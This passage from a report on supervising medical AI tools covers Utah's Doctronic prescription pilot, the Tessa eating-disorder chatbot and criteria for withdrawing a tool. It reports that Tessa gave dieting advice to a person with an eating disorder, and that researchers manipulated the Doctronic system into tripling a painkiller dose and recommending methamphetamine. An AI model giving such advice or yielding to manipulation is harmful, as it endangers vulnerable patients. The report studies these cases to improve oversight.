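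As review shrinks, it also becomes less clear who is accountable to an injured patient. Under the agreement, the state will not discipline a physician whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. This is fair to a physician who never saw the case, but it makes the company's liability more important. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the Office proposed to delete the disclaimer and exempt renewals from the cap.

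### Tessa, a chatbot that changed after its trial

A fault rate applies only to the version of the system that produced the reviewed outputs. The best-known case of an organisation relying on evidence about an earlier version involves Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity.

Tessa began as a programme to prevent eating disorders, using replies its developers had written in advance. Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022). Women who used Tessa became less concerned about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

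In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried NEDA's chatbot Tessa. She received dieting advice, including a suggestion to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took the chatbot offline after she made her experience public.

NPR reported in June 2023 that Cass, the company that operated Tessa, had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature to the software. Cass's chief executive said the company's contract with NEDA covered the upgrade. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about the change and that the charity would not have approved it.

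The trial had tested a chatbot that could send only prewritten replies, so it provided no evidence about a feature that could write new ones. NEDA could not have increased its checks in response to a change it did not know about. A clinic's contract with a vendor should therefore require notice before any change that can affect what recipients receive, and let the clinic refuse the change or test it first.

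### When full review should return

A new version of the model is the clearest reason to return to full review. A vendor can also change a tool's behaviour by rewriting its instructions, adding a source of information or moving a threshold. Doctronic's physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals too cautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If the company does this, the extra renewals will be ones that the old version would have sent to a physician. Physicians should review all of these before they go out, whatever phase the pilot has reached.

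Utah's agreement requires the Office's written approval for changes to the plan, but does not require a return to full review when Doctronic updates its software. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a broader concern from Michelle Mello of Stanford that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption without the scrutiny it received at the start.

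If a company had to start again with 250 patients after every update, it would never leave phase 1, and it might put off repairs to avoid the delay. For small changes, a quicker test is to run the new version on stored cases and compare its decisions with the old version's. If the two agree on 990 of 1,000 cases, physicians can concentrate on the ten that differ. This test does not work when the AI's questions change, because stored conversations contain no answers to new questions. A wholly new model may ask different questions, so it should go back to full review.

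New recipients are another reason to restore full review, because people who volunteer for a pilot may be healthier or more careful than those who join later. The Office acknowledges that it does not know how its users select themselves. If the anxiety clinic opened its chatbot to teenagers, it would have to review all their messages while still sampling those of adults.

The same applies to a new task. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, hopes to add injectable drugs, such as some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Success with blood-pressure tablets would be weak evidence that the system can handle injectable drugs safely, so each new group of drugs should start in phase 1.

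After a serious fault, the organisation should restore full review of similar outputs the same day, before it knows the cause. It should also search earlier outputs for the same fault, because if reviewers checked only 10% of them and found one case, they probably missed several others. If Utah's physicians found that the AI had renewed a drug despite a dangerous interaction, they should check every patient taking that combination.

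At 90 seconds a message, reviewing a 10% sample of the clinic's messages takes nine hours a day and needs two reviewers, while full review needs 15. A clinic that has dismissed or reassigned the other 13 cannot restore full review when it has to. It should decide beforehand what it would do instead, such as sending only pre-approved texts until it can review all other messages.

### Stages for therapy tools

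Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024) propose a different path in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, comparing therapy tools with self-driving cars, which take over more of the driving in stages.

| Stage | What the tool does | What the therapist does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Small, well-defined tasks, such as summarising a session | Delivers the therapy |
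| Collaborative | Drafts parts of the therapy, such as feedback on a patient's worksheet | Checks and adapts the drafts |
| Fully autonomous | Assesses the patient, then chooses and delivers the treatment | Has no direct part in it |

They do not assume that therapy tools should ever reach the last stage. They also want developers to evaluate safety, including how a tool handles suicide risk, before evaluating how well it treats people.

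These stages differ in what the tool does, whereas Utah's phases differ in when and how much physicians review its work. Doctronic's AI has done the whole task since the first day, which resembles the collaborative stage. Phases 2 and 3 would move it to a supervised form of the autonomous stage. Skipping the assistive stage is easier to defend for renewals than for therapy, because a renewal is a narrow decision that a physician can check against guidelines. A pharmacist also sees the renewal before the patient gets the medicine, while a therapy chatbot's reply has no such second check.

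Starting with small tasks lets therapists learn how a tool goes wrong while the stakes are low. But a tool that summarises sessions well may still reply badly to a suicidal patient, so the new task at each stage needs full review at the start. Stade and colleagues set no number of cases for moving on. Utah sets numbers but no pass mark, so an organisation could complete the required number of cases and still not know whether it had succeeded.

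The anxiety clinic could combine the two approaches. Its chatbot would first suggest exercises to psychologists, then draft messages for them to approve. The clinic would let it send ordinary exercise messages without approval only after a set number of patients had used it for several months without a serious fault, and supervisors had caught most of the seeded errors. A person would still decide when to end treatment and reply to patients who mention self-harm, because these cases are too rare for the clinic to gather enough evidence.

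On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more health pilots, which apply some lessons from the first. August AI will renew prescriptions from a list of about 148 drugs, starting with the lower-risk ones. According to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, its agreement adds clearer liability terms, better access to health records and third-party evaluation. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for pelvic-floor disorders, and that physical therapists will review them in the first phase.

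The third company, Nolla Health, will go further than Doctronic by issuing first prescriptions, for acne creams and similar treatments. The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already* reports that two physicians must approve each prescription for at least four weeks and 100 patients. The second physician may catch some faults that the first misses, but even if they find none in 100 cases, the fault rate could still be as high as 3%. That may be tolerable for an acne cream, where the likely harm is a skin reaction, but it would be far too high for a drug that prevents clots.

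### Withdrawing a tool

Either the state or Doctronic can end the Utah agreement at any time and for any reason. The agreement also becomes void if the company fails to meet its obligations and cannot produce an adequate plan to correct this. But it specifies no particular result that would require the state to stop. The state's decision matters all the more because the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

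An organisation should write down such results before launch, when it has less to lose by being strict. It should withdraw a tool if any of these is true:

- The tool has caused serious harm, or would have done so if someone had not stepped in by luck, and nobody can find the cause or show that a repair works.
- Its rate of serious faults stays above the agreed limit after the vendor has tried to fix it.
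- It needs full review, and the organisation can neither staff the review nor narrow the service enough to manage.
- The vendor changes it without notice, withholds records or leaves a known weakness open.
- Recipients do no better with it than they would with the help they could otherwise get.

The fourth criterion can be hard to apply. In March, security researchers announced that they had manipulated the system behind Utah's pilot into tripling a dose of pain medicine and recommending methamphetamine. According to Axios, they said flaws remained after they had alerted Doctronic. The Office concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely and block controlled substances. That is a fair reason to continue while a physician approves every renewal, but not to enter phase 2 before the weaknesses are fixed, because a patient who wanted more of a medicine could then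 try the same tricks with no physician approving the renewal.

The fifth criterion requires a comparison that few organisations make. In the spring the Office had no robust evidence that the Doctronic pilot benefits patients, because it had left most measurements of benefit to later phases. Pavelle estimates that not taking medicines as prescribed accounts for 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting a prescription. If the pilot reduced that difficulty, patients would lose that benefit when it stopped. To find out, the state would have to check whether the pilot's users go without their medicines less often than similar patients who renew in the usual way.

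Withdrawing a tool also requires a plan for the people who depend on it. If Doctronic were withdrawn, its patients would have at most 90 days of medicine left, and those without a doctor would need help finding one in that time. NEDA had already decided to close its staffed helpline when it took Tessa offline, so people who came to the charity for help were about to lose both.
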